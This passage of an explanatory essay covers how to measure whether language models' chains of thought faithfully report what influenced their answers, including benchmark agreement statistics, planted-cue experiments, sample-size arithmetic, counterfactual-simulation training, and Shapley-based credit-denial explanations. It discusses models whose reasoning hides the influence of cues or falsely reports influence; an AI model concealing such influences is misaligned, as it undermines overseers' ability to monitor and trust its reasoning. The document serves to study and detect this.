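Verdicts on individual chains have also been unreliable. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares several tests with its own labels of which chains are faithful, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a set of logic questions, tests that altered the chain or shuffled the options scored at most 0.30, and some scored below zero.

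No published study appears to have planted several cues of known strength in a model and checked whether these measures recover them. Plunkett and colleagues came closest when they trained models to follow secret weights in choosing between options. The weights they estimated from the models' choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87. Imperfect training, imperfect estimates, or both could explain why the correlations were below 1.

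*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and separately scores how well a model learned the weights and how well it reports the weights it actually uses. The planted preferences are linear, so the attributes' contributions add up. A harder test would plant two cues that interact, or two that are each enough on their own, because the methods for calculating shares disagree in those cases.

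### How many runs does an estimate take?

If an experimenter can read the answer's probability directly and the model writes no reasoning, one run per condition is enough. Otherwise the experimenter has to sample answers and count them. With *n* runs in each of two conditions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the probabilities p₁ and p₀ is about

margin = 1.96 · √[ ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ) / n ]

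Suppose the model answers B 75% of the time with the suggestion and 25% without it. After 100 runs per condition, the experimenter would know the effect, 0.50, to within about 0.12. Narrowing that to 0.05 would take 576 runs per condition. If both probabilities were close to 0.5, it would take about 770.

Small effects need far more runs. When both probabilities are near 0.5, reducing the margin of error to 0.03 takes more than 2,100 runs per condition, and an effect of 0.03 would still be barely distinguishable from zero. Interactions also need many runs, because their estimates combine the errors from four conditions. In the earlier table of two cues, the interaction was 0.10. With 100 runs per condition, its margin would be 0.17, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether the cues interacted. A margin of 0.05 would take about 1,100 runs in each of the four conditions.

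Comparing the same inputs under both conditions can reduce the number of samples needed, because differences between inputs cancel out. Arcuschin and colleagues used this approach, and all 52 of their effects passed a strict test for paired decisions, yet 17 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Those intervals are probably too wide, because the formula they used treats the paired decisions as two independent samples.

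Step-by-step estimates take the most computation. Du and colleagues ran the model 50 times from each step, or 10,000 runs for a chain of 200 steps. They therefore tested whether another model could find the important steps just by reading them. In one solution to a geometry problem, a step about a possible error in the setup changed nothing, but a similar step about a possible error in one point's coordinates raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

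The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allows. Judges trained on measured examples reached about half of that maximum when the answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. Reading is therefore a poor substitute for the reruns, at least for small models on mathematics problems.

### The case for verdicts

Verdicts can be cheap enough to use in training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, run a model once with a cue and once without it. A second model reads the chain of thought from the run with the cue and predicts the answer from the run without it:

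score = 1 if the predicted answer = the actual answer, otherwise 0

If the user's suggestion changed the answer and the chain of thought doesn't make that clear, the prediction will probably be wrong. A statement in the chain that the model followed the suggestion will also mislead the predictor if the suggestion changed nothing. The score therefore penalises both hidden influences and false reports of influence, unlike a plain count of mentions.

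Training gpt-oss-120b on this signal raised its combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms by about 35 points, but the gain did not carry over to cues that argued against an option. Each question with a cue took two runs, so 1,000 training questions would take about 2,000 runs. An experimenter could instead use roughly that many runs to measure one cue's effect on one question to within 0.05. Single verdicts are noisy, but training and comparisons between models depend on averages over many questions.

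The drawback is that a threshold misses any effect that doesn't cross it. If the suggestion made answer B much more likely without changing the model's top choice, the training would reward a chain of thought that treated the suggestion as irrelevant.

A disclosure verdict also has the advantage of requiring no rule for dividing interactions. If the suggestion and the option's position affect the answer only in combination, a reader can check whether the chain mentions each one without deciding how to split their joint effect. This check gives the same result whether the experimenter measures effects in probabilities or log-odds.

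Sometimes the size of an effect is legally irrelevant. US lending rules forbid lenders to treat applicants differently because of their race, so a small effect is no defence. A yes-or-no verdict suits such a rule, but reaching one still takes careful measurement. A test with 1,600 pairs of applications and the strict significance threshold that Arcuschin and colleagues needed for testing many attributes would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points, if a fifth of the pairs differed. If a lender's model passed, reporting that any effect of race was probably smaller than about 5 points would be more honest than reporting "no bias found", because the test could not show that race had no effect.

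### Which comparison does a rejected applicant need?

When a US lender refuses credit, it must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". The notice doesn't state how much each reason counted, but the lender needs a way to rank the factors to decide which to include. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for credit-scoring models. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors, and lists the largest contributors.

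The first choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why this applicant was refused instead of approved. The official guidance on the rules gives a similar example, comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. If an applicant's income is far below the 75th-percentile profile's but similar to that of most people who barely passed, income would be a misleading reason for the refusal.

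The second choice is how to treat interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5:

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction from correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
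| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the lender ranked factors by Shapley value, a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But the notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances. If the figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would help this applicant more than correcting either listed factor, and the notice would give no reason to check it.

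Ranking by single corrections would also select a poor pair, credit history and credit use. Correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because correcting the first already removes the whole joint effect. Correcting missed payments and inquiries would lower them by 5.5. The best pair is missed payments and either one of the interacting factors, for a reduction of 7, and neither ranking selects it. Single corrections also miss redundant factors.

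Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful leaves such choices open, and that they must be made partly according to the explanation's purpose. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models, where the same attribution method gives different results depending on what the researcher wants to explain. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to compare the current application with a corrected one. An investigator looking for racial discrimination would instead keep the finances fixed and change only the applicant's race.
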